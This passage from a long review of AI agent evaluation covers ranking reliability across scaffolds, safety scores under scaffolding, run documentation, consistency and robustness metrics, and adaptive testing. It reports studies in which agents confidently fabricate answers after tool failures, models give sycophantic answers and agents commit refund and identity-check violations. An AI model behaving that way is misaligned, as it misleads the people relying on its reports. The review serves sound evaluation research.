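
Reliability is different for a ranking of complete systems, because the variance between scaffolds and the model-by-scaffold variance count as signal, and every remaining source of noise shrinks as tasks are added. If the scaffold variance is 0.5 and the task-by-scaffold variance is 1.0 (also invented), the signal is 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. With 50 tasks, the noise is (1.5 + 1.0 + 3.29)/50, or about 0.12, and reliability is 0.95.

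### Rankings of systems and rankings of models

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated these variances from a larger set of Holistic Agent Leaderboard results, with 29,923 rollouts, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. It counted the same model at two reasoning settings as two models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
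|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
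| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks rank complete systems reliably, with reliability values from 0.935 to 0.994, but the values for models alone range from 0.148 to 0.841. A leaderboard that reliably shows which listed agent is best may therefore still be a poor guide to which model is best. Readers often want the model ranking, since new products typically combine a familiar model with a new scaffold.

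Unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097, the gain on τ-bench Airline. Online Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and its reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. The main obstacle there is that the two scaffolds favor different companies' models, as Kapoor and colleagues had noticed.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated what they call inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks match under two scaffolds. It ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These values are close to the benchmarks' model reliabilities, 0.148 and 0.841, and under the published formulas the two measures should nearly match only when the ranking comes from a single scaffold. The middle column of reliabilities therefore seems to apply to a tester who uses one scaffold. Averaging over two would raise the reliability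 of Online Mind2Web to roughly 0.25, which is still poor.

### How firm the estimates are

The individual values are reported to three decimal places but are much less certain than that. For inter-scaffold reliability on Online Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, the data contain 13 models but only 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so just one model ran with both scaffolds. One model is too few to reliably estimate how scaffolds affect the ranking of all 13.

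One of the three scaffolds that Hardy and colleagues list for τ-bench is the few-shot scaffold, which Kapoor and colleagues had excluded because its examples leaked test tasks. Unless someone fixed it before the later runs, some of the measured difference between scaffolds may come from the leak.

The values also depend on which models are compared. If the models are about equally good, the model variance is small and reliability is low, even if the benchmark is well designed. A test that can't separate this year's leading models from each other might still easily separate them from models released three years ago.

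The broad pattern is more reliable. Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis across all nine benchmarks, leaving out one benchmark, model, or benchmark-scaffold pairing at a time, and the main variances changed little. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, which separates models better than any other benchmark in the set, caused the largest drop.

These coefficients apply only to the order of the models. Comparing a score with a fixed threshold requires the score itself to be reliable, which is a stricter standard. If a company deploys only agents that solve at least 80% of tasks, a scaffold that adds ten points to every model's score can change which models qualify without changing their ranking. Hardy and colleagues found that the scores themselves were less reliable than the rankings on every benchmark, with reliability close to zero on several.

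### Spreading tasks across benchmarks

A model may happen to suit one benchmark, which adds another source of noise when ranking models on agent work in general. More tasks from the same benchmark don't reduce this noise either. Hardy and colleagues project that a single benchmark would rank models with a reliability of about 0.44, and that the same number of tasks spread across all nine benchmarks would reach 0.75.

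Their variance estimates show where the gain comes from. Model variance is about 0.61, model-by-benchmark variance 0.27, model-by-scaffold variance 0.13, and model-by-benchmark-by-scaffold variance 0.30. With one benchmark and one scaffold, and ignoring noise from individual tasks, reliability is 0.61 divided by the sum of the four, or about 0.46. With nine benchmarks, the two terms that involve benchmarks shrink to a ninth, and reliability rises to about 0.76. The model-by-scaffold term stays at 0.13 and becomes the largest source of noise.

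Pooling could also save money. Running the full leaderboard costs more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of 0.71. When Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 15 tasks per benchmark, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all tasks. Small samples therefore lose little information, though the full ranking may itself be wrong.

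Comparing the pooled estimates with benchmarks outside the set is a better test. On four such benchmarks, agreement averaged 0.79 on a scale where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of the leaderboard's scores. The pooled estimates agreed more closely on all four, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models and the advantage wasn't clearly greater than chance on any single benchmark.

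### Safety scores under different scaffolds

All of these benchmarks measure abilities. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether measures of dispositions hold when the scaffold changes. The study ran six leading models on benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers in total. In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second uses several cooperating agents. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines their answers.

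On average, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because many of the questions were multiple choice and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split them up. The copies of the model then answered an open question, and a final step had to turn their replies into a choice.

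In a separate comparison, removing the multiple-choice options changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. A program extracted the chosen option in one format, while a language model judged free text in the other, so the change may come from the grading rather than the models' behavior. Either way, a safety score for a bare model may not apply to a product built on it.

Large changes in opposite directions can nearly cancel out in the averages. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, an average gain of only one point. This is why scaffolds can matter a great deal to someone choosing between two models, even though Gringras found that they explain only 0.5% of the overall variation in results.

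Gringras also calculated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 for a composite of the four benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. A single safety score would rank models fairly well at the top of that range and be useless at the bottom. The interval is too wide to show whether safety scores generalize, which is a good reason not to approve or reject a model based on one composite number. Even a reliable composite could conceal a specific weakness. On the sycophancy test, only 33.8% of direct answers were free of sycophancy, by far the lowest result of the four benchmarks.

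Gringras recommends testing each combination of model and scaffold that someone intends to deploy. The opposite shifts are enough to support that advice, without the uncertain coefficient. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, was also the main model used to build the testing software. The map-reduce result held when Gringras left Opus out, but a replication with independently built software would be more convincing.

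### What another team needs to repeat a run

If results depend this much on the scaffold, a team that wants to check them has to know exactly what the first team ran. Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited papers for five kinds of information, scoring each 0 if it was absent, 0.5 if it was partly there and 1 if it was complete. Papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 for disclosure, while papers on static benchmarks averaged 0.66.

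| Information | What a complete record includes | Mean, 8 agent papers | Mean, 4 static papers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Benchmark | Version, subset of tasks, version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | Scaffold version, instructions, tools, stopping rule, exact software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Model name, provider, randomness settings, attempts per task, date of the run | 0.56 | 0.50 |
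| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time, money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each type, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The agent papers score lower because they leave out costs, describe the benchmark version less exactly and rarely count failures by type. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold, which static benchmarks don't have to describe, pulls the agent papers' average down, but the table doesn't support this. The agent papers' mean for scaffold and environment is 0.44, which is above their overall mean. Without it, the overall mean would fall to 0.36.

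Some seemingly minor omissions can prevent another team from repeating a test exactly. Testers often package the software environment as a container image, a snapshot that others can download and run. Most refer to the image by a label such as "latest", which its owner can later move to a different image. A digest, a long code calculated from the image's contents, always identifies the same image. None of the eight agent papers gave a digest.

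The date of a run also matters, because a hosting service can change the model it serves. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI, which hosts models, switched to a new version of DeepSeek R1 on the day it came out but kept the same model name. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to various hosts, could by default send consecutive requests to copies of a model compressed to different degrees. When a service refused requests because an agent had sent too many, some agents failed without reporting an error, and the benchmark counted the task as a wrong answer.

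A full record would let a second team recognize such problems, but it wouldn't always let them repeat the run. If a company has withdrawn the old version of its model, outsiders can't test it again. The original logs are then the best remaining evidence, and Kapoor and colleagues published all of theirs. Even when everything is still available, an exact repeat may give a different score because agents' behavior varies between runs.

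Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that testing software automatically write a standard record after every run, and they supply small additions that do this for two open-source tools. This approach seems more promising than asking authors to remember the details months later. The audit covered only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well AI companies and leaderboards document the results they publish now.

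### The Evaluation Context Protocol

*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) proposes a standard way for testing software to communicate with an agent during a run, whereas a record describes the run afterwards. At present, a test written for an agent built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for making scaffolds, generally won't work on an agent built with another toolkit, such as CrewAI. Testing a model with several scaffolds therefore takes a lot of work.

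The protocol has three commands. The first starts the agent and retrieves its name and capabilities, the second advances it by one turn, and the third clears its memory before the next test. After each turn, the agent returns its answer to the user, a list of the tools it used and their inputs, and a short account of its reasons that is safe to show evaluators. A tester can set conditions for each of these outputs, and the agent fails if it violates any condition. Wattamwar and colleagues have written adapters that connect the protocol to four toolkits, including LangChain and CrewAI.

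An agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Stricter pass conditions could have made it fail. When a customer asks for an impossible change, the tester could require the agent to look up the booking and explain the refusal, as well as leave the database unchanged.

The third item, the agent's account of its reasons, is weaker evidence. Several of the adapters simply join together the model's reasoning text, which may not match what the agent did. The list of tool calls also omits what each tool returned, so a tester can't use it to check whether the agent reported the results correctly.

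The protocol doesn't yet solve the problem of reproduction either. Its reports are unsigned files that anyone could edit. Wattamwar and colleagues plan to add codes that identify the exact test, agent version and model, which would cover some of what Moghadasi and Ghaderi found missing. They say they have built a working design but haven't shown that it catches more faults than checking final answers does. They also plan to run an identical test on equivalent agents built with different toolkits and measure how often the verdicts agree. Without that result, a tester whose model passes with one toolkit and fails with another can't be sure whether the scaffold or the adapter caused the difference.

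## Measuring whether an agent behaves the same way twice

Variation between runs makes an agent's score harder to reproduce, but it is also worth measuring because it affects anyone who depends on the agent. For example, a customer-service agent might grant a refund on Monday and refuse an identical request on Tuesday, a fault that a single run can't reveal.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides agent reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. These dimensions come from industries where failures can kill people. The US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to run deterministically, and the US nuclear regulator sets response times for reactor computers. Car and aircraft makers test their systems with failed sensors and under extreme conditions. Nuclear risk assessments model thousands of ways a reactor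 can fail. Aviation also has a target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

A reliability target needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and a measure of exposure, such as flight hours. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim means little without a failure definition, stated conditions and documented evidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept that nobody has settled how to define failure or operating conditions for agents, and offer twelve scores from 0 to 1 as a working substitute. The scores can be used to compare agents, but they don't give a failure rate over time in service.

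| Dimension | Metric | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and tool use vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and field names change |
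| | Prompt | Accuracy when users word the request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are |

### The experiment

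The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, with one scaffold per benchmark. The first benchmark was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, files and code. The second was τ-bench's airline domain, cut to 26 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. It then attempted five GPT-4o rewordings of each task, a version with injected tool faults, and a version with altered data formats. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the record of each run for rule violations.

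Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the team set it to zero wherever the model allowed this. Runs still differed, because rounding errors vary with the load on the server. Agents that run at higher temperatures may be less consistent than these results suggest.

### Outcome consistency

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs. The variance of its pass-or-fail results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². Outcome consistency is the average over all T tasks:

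$$\text{outcome consistency}=\frac{(2p_1-1)^2+(2p_2-1)^2+\dots+(2p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

Two agents can both have 50% accuracy even if one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other solves each task in half of its attempts.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |
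| Eight successes in a row on one random task | 50% | 0.4% |
| At least one success in eight tries at that task | 50% | 99.6% |
| Success on all of eight different random tasks | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Agent A repeats its successes far more reliably, but the last row shows that it has no advantage on a stream of unrelated tasks. Its consistency helps when tasks recur, or when its owner learns which half of them it can do and sends the rest to a person. Agent B is the better choice when someone can easily check each answer and rerun the agent if it fails, as a programmer with a good set of tests can.

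Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. These scores are slightly too high, because with only five runs per task, the outcomes often agree more than they should by chance. An agent that truly succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, and a reported 0.83 corresponds to about 0.79. An earlier version of the formula produced scores that were too low, because it gave zero to any task on which the runs disagreed at all. The team corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake.

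The formula also uses only passes and failures, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question counts as perfectly consistent. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran medical-records agents five times per task and compared the orders the agents placed. With Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7, the orders differed between runs on all 43 tasks where the agent ordered anything. On 22 of those tasks, the benchmark reported the same failure every time. The study used two small open models, so its rates may not apply to leading models.

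### Results from newer models

The tracker doesn't yet include models from late 2026. The closest thing to a replication is *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed five runs of each of 66 tasks on Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a computer's command line. Claude Opus 5.5 passed some runs and failed others on 27% of tasks, compared with 30% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 36% for Claude Opus 5, and 42% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1.

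Each of these tasks split either four to one or three to two, so the shares imply an outcome consistency of roughly 0.59 to 0.83, which is within the range of the older models on the tracker. The comparison is loose because the tasks and scaffolds were different, but it gives no sign that newer models have solved the problem. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol varied less than their predecessors, but chance could explain the differences. On a second benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 varied more than Opus 5.

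Five runs is also a small sample. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 through two sets of five runs on Agents' Last Exam. In one set, results changed on 25% of 87 tasks. The other set covered 50 of those tasks, and results changed on 46% of them.

### Whether varied action paths are a fault

Agents pick similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. Scores on the tracker range from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Rabanser and colleagues count this variation against an agent because it makes audits and rollbacks harder. They concede that flexibility can help an agent get around obstacles, and they let users leave out these two metrics.

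Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested whether agents make more errors on questions where their approach varies between runs. Four models answered 200 questions that required combining several documents, ten times each. They were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they took at most two different paths, and 41% to 65% of the time where they took four or more. Much of this gap reflects difficulty, since hard questions cause both more varied paths and more mistakes. Once Mehta controlled for difficulty, the association disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and weakened for the other models. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since 61% of Claude's errors came on questions where it hardly varied its approach.

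Variation in an agent's path between runs is a warning sign, but not in itself a good reason to lower its score. It makes little difference whether an agent reads a customer's booking before or after the refund policy, but it matters a great deal whether it orders the same dose of a drug each time. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared only the orders an agent places, which seems a better basis for a consistency score than comparing every step.

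### Faults and rewordings

Fault robustness is the ratio of an agent's accuracy with injected faults to its normal accuracy, capped at 1:

$$R_{\text{fault}}=\min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_{0}},\,1\right)$$

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. So does one that drops from 20% to 18%.

Eight of the 15 agents score 1.00 on the tracker, and the lowest score is 0.81. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully, but their test is mild. The software injects a fault into 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent sees a fault in about 2% of calls. Most of those faults are obvious errors such as timeouts, and only 5% are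 incomplete data.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tests agents with tool faults that reach them directly, many of which persist however often the agent retries. Across 2,100 runs, four agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases and confidently stated a wrong answer in 6% to 26%. Incomplete data did the most damage. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents confidently stated a wrong answer in 38% of runs, compared with 15% when the system denied access. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the correct total was $48,750. Two of the agents were older Llama models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 also confidently stated a wrong answer in 19% of its runs.

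Rabanser and colleagues tested each kind of problem separately, but deployed agents may face several at once. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines tool faults with reworded tasks, but it ran each combination only twice and used older models.

Rewording separates the agents more clearly, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. At the low end, an agent loses about a quarter of its successes when users write with typos and abbreviations. Some rewordings also change the task. One sample question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording names Paris, which saves the agent two steps. Easier versions can offset losses on other rewordings, so the test may understate how sensitive agents are to wording.

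### Stated confidence

The Brier score compares an agent's stated confidence c, from 0 to 1, with the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 so that higher is better:

$$\text{Brier score}=1-\frac{(c_1-y_1)^2+(c_2-y_2)^2+\dots+(c_T-y_T)^2}{T}$$

An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Over many tasks, it loses least by stating its true chance of success.

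The score needs a baseline, because an agent can do fairly well by reporting the same confidence on every task. An agent that succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence gets 0.75. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. An agent with 80% accuracy that always reports 80% gets 0.84, while the tracker's most accurate agent, at 80.0% accuracy, scored 0.81. Twelve of the 15 agents scored lower than they would have by reporting their own average accuracy after every task. An agent doesn't have that average in advance, but its owner could measure it.

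Among the three predictability metrics, agents do worst on discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The agents score between 0.54 and 0.75. Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, while discrimination on GAIA has stagnated or worsened. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their accuracy even modestly by setting aside the answers they were least sure of.

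A reviewer on PREreview, a preprint review site, objects that a model's rating of itself depends on how the tester words the question. Rabanser and colleagues reply that ordinary users of leading models have no other way to estimate confidence. But users can also run the agent several times and check whether its answers agree. In a comparison of three models, Mehta found that disagreement between runs predicted errors with a discrimination of 0.65 to 0.74, against 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence. When the models answered only if three runs agreed, they answered 54% to 62% of the questions and got 87% to 88% of those right. Running the agent three times triples the cost, and an agent that issues refunds would need a copy of the database for the repeated runs.

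### Violations and their severity

The safety score is one minus the chance of a violation times its expected severity:

$$R_{\text{Saf}}=1-P(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

Each rule violation has a severity of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). On τ-bench, the rules include checking a customer's identity and refunding the right amount. Recent models break them much less often than older ones, and wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation.

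Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging could hide rare disasters. That reason is sound, but it also applies to the safety score, which is itself an average. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. Pan and colleagues, who use the same formula, warn that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Aviation sets a separate limit for each class of severity, with the strictest for the worst. Rabanser and colleagues' count of τ-bench violations at each level of severity is closer to that practice than their safety score is.

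The judge is another weak point. GPT-4o rates errors from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example. But the calculation treats those ratings as medium and gives them half weight. The team lists the reliance on a language model as a limitation and plans to add human checks.

Results from Kaynar and colleagues suggest that agreement between judges depends on what they are judging. When two language models sorted runs into categories of behavior, their agreement was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the same models compared final answers with known correct ones, it was 0.91. Finding violations in a long record seems closer to sorting behavior. For refunds, a program could compare the amount paid with the amount due, so that a judge would be needed only for the less clear-cut rules.

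### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

The overall score is the equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, but predictability affects the ranking most because it varies most between agents. It ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, compared with 0.69 to 0.84 for consistency and 0.84 to 0.99 for robustness. If consistency counted double, the top two agents would be nearly tied. The score also doesn't include how often an agent succeeds. One agent with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.76, higher than another with 52.8% accuracy, which scores 0.73.

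The PREreview reviewer asks for guidance on choosing weights for different uses. Sediqin and colleagues don't use weights, and instead report each of their four checks separately and trust a result only if it passes all of them. This seems the better design for deployment decisions, because good calibration doesn't make up for an agent issuing refunds inconsistently.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy rose steeply. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

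How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the scores are compared. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, but reliability has less room to rise because even its lowest score is high. The best agent's shortfall from a perfect score is about a quarter of the worst agent's for accuracy and about two-fifths for reliability. Reliability still lags by this measure, but by less than in the raw scores.

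Accuracy and reliability are not independent. The six most accurate agents on the tracker are also the six most reliable, and an agent with 99% accuracy can't have an outcome consistency below 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make an agent reliable, but point out that current agents are far from perfect.

In *New Paper*, a post on the earlier preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last, so they doubt that progress will follow a straight line through their results, which would reach full reliability in about three years. Their experiment can't test that expectation, because an agent with 99.9% accuracy fails about once in a thousand runs and the repeated airline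 test gives each model only 130 runs.

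## Adaptive testing of coding agents

Repeating every task several times multiplies an already high cost. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running one agent through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. Much of that money goes toward results that are easy to predict. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the top two agents on the benchmark's leaderboard, which had each solved 396 tasks. Both had solved the same 378 tasks and neither had solved another 86, so only the remaining 36 could help tell them apart.

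An adaptive test is designed to use its budget on informative tasks like those 36. Finding them requires a model of how likely each agent is to solve each task, and item response theory provides one.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest version is the Rasch model. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and sets the log-odds of success equal to the difference:

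$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta-\beta$$

An agent succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% of the time on a task one unit easier, and 12% of the time on a task two units harder. A program estimates the abilities and difficulties together by searching for values that make the recorded successes and failures probable. The success rate depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point is arbitrary. Analysts often set it at the average ability.

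With this scale, testers can compare agents that attempted different tasks. Suppose one agent solves 50% of tasks with difficulty 1, and another solves 60% of tasks with difficulty 0. The first has an ability of 1 and the second about 0.4, so the first agent is stronger despite its lower percentage.

Ge and colleagues split ability into two parts, one for the model and one for the scaffold:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta_{\text{model}}+\theta_{\text{scaffold}}-\beta$$

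Separating the effect of an agent's model from that of its scaffold makes it possible to combine leaderboards that have few agents in common, because the same models and scaffolds often appear on several leaderboards in different pairings. It also makes it possible to forecast how an untested pairing would perform.

The team tested the model's predictions on four coding benchmarks. Agents repair software in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, work at a command line in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and in GSO must make programs run nearly as fast as an expert did. For each benchmark, the team hid some of the results, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The ceiling in the table is the AUC of a model fitted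 to all the data, including the hidden results.

| What the team hid | Benchmark | Simple baseline | Prediction | Ceiling |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Some tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Some pairings of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
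| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| A whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| | GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

In a fourth setting, the team hid scattered individual results. The sum of two abilities predicted these results almost as well as a separate ability for each agent did.

Predictions for new pairings of agents and tasks come close to the ceiling, while predictions for new tasks close 30% to 54% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. For new pairings, the baseline uses each task's average success rate as its prediction and already scores about 0.85. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing which tasks are hard, and the rest comes from knowing the agent.

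### Choosing the next task

An adaptive test starts with a provisional estimate of the agent's ability, such as the average ability of earlier agents. The testing program picks the unused task that is most informative at that ability, runs the agent on it and updates the estimate. It repeats these steps until the estimate's standard error falls below a preset limit.

Suppose the starting estimate of an agent's ability is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The first task has a difficulty of 0, and the agent passes, which raises the estimate to about 0.40. The next task has a difficulty near 0.40. If the agent fails it, the estimate drops to about 0.07. The changes to the estimate get smaller as results accumulate.

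Under the Rasch model, the information from a task is P(1 − P), where P is the agent's chance of success. It is highest, at 0.25, when the task matches the agent's ability, because P is then 0.5 and the result is hardest to predict. A task two units too easy or too hard has P = 0.88 or 0.12 and provides about 0.105. Information adds up across tasks, so 40 matched tasks provide a total of 10, and about 95 mismatched tasks provide the same. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total, or 0.32 in both cases.

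*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) replayed adaptive tests on 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, using task difficulties from other runs. Estimates from 25 adaptive tasks missed the full benchmark score by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.8 points for 25 random tasks scored with the same statistical model. Because error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, random selection would need a little over twice as many tasks to match the adaptive test. The simple percentage solved in 25 random tasks was off by 7.0 points, because it doesn't account for how difficult those tasks were.

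Bulut also reports a correlation of 0.98 between the abilities estimated from 25 adaptive tasks and those from all 500. The correlation is so high partly because the runs' scores range from 0.4% to 79.2%. An error of 3.2 points is small compared with that range but large compared with the 8.8-point gap that Liu and colleagues found between the first and thirtieth agents. A short adaptive test can therefore place a new agent roughly, but it can't rank the top agents.

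A good starting estimate helps mainly in very short tests. When Ge and colleagues started from the sum of the model's and scaffold's abilities, the average error before the first task was 0.79 units. Random selection with a vague starting estimate needed about ten tasks to get that close. After about 40 tasks, all the methods they compared had similar errors.

The savings look much larger on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark on which Truong and colleagues needed 31 items instead of 4,985 to reach 95% reliability, a saving of 99.4%. Much of that probably comes from the benchmark being far longer than an overall estimate requires. Random selection is a fairer comparison, and it hadn't reached the same reliability after 50 items. Truong and colleagues also tried adaptive selection from only 1% of the benchmark's items, and they conclude that the variety of available items matters as well as the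 selection rule.

### Changing the tasks and keeping the scale

When developers replace tasks in a test, they need to link the old version to the new one, usually with a set of anchor items that appear in both. Suppose ten anchors have an average difficulty of 0.5 in the first version and −0.3 in the second. If the anchors haven't become easier, the two versions must have different zero points. Adding 0.8 to every ability and difficulty in the second version puts both on the same scale.

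Leaks undermine this linking. If the solution to one anchor enters the training data, new agents may find that anchor three units easier. The average difficulty of the ten anchors then drops by 0.3, and the link adds 0.3 to every new agent's estimated ability, so one leaked task looks like general progress. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), on items that work differently for different groups of test-takers, warns that a badly chosen anchor can hide such faults in some items and falsely suggest them in others. Testers can drop suspicious anchors and repeat the analysis until the set is stable. Using fewer anchors lowers the risk of including a bad one but makes the link less precise.

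Shared test-takers can also link separately calibrated parts of a benchmark. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models' results this way, since every model answers every item. This is rarely possible with people, because few will sit through every item. The method works for AI only as long as the old models remain available and unchanged.

A common scale also lets evaluators track one product over time. Truong and colleagues estimate the safety of GPT-3.5 at −0.63 in January 2023, 0.79 in March, 0.99 in June and 0.02 in November. Under the Rasch model, an item that the June version had a 50% chance of passing would be one that the November version had a 27% chance of passing. Anyone who relied on the June result would have missed this drop. It shows a change in behavior on the benchmark, which could include fewer needless refusals. Truong and colleagues exclude safety evaluation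 from their framework, yet both this example and AIR-Bench measure safety.

### Predicting difficulty before anyone attempts the task

Testers could skip calibration if they could judge a task's difficulty by reading it. Ge and colleagues first estimated difficulties from past results. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rate the tasks on features such as the complexity of the repair, and had another model turn each task's text into a list of numbers. They fitted a linear formula that predicts difficulty from the ratings and these numbers. The formula also used the tests and the expert's solution, which the agent doesn't see. On GSO, including the solution raised accuracy from 0.728 to 0.774.

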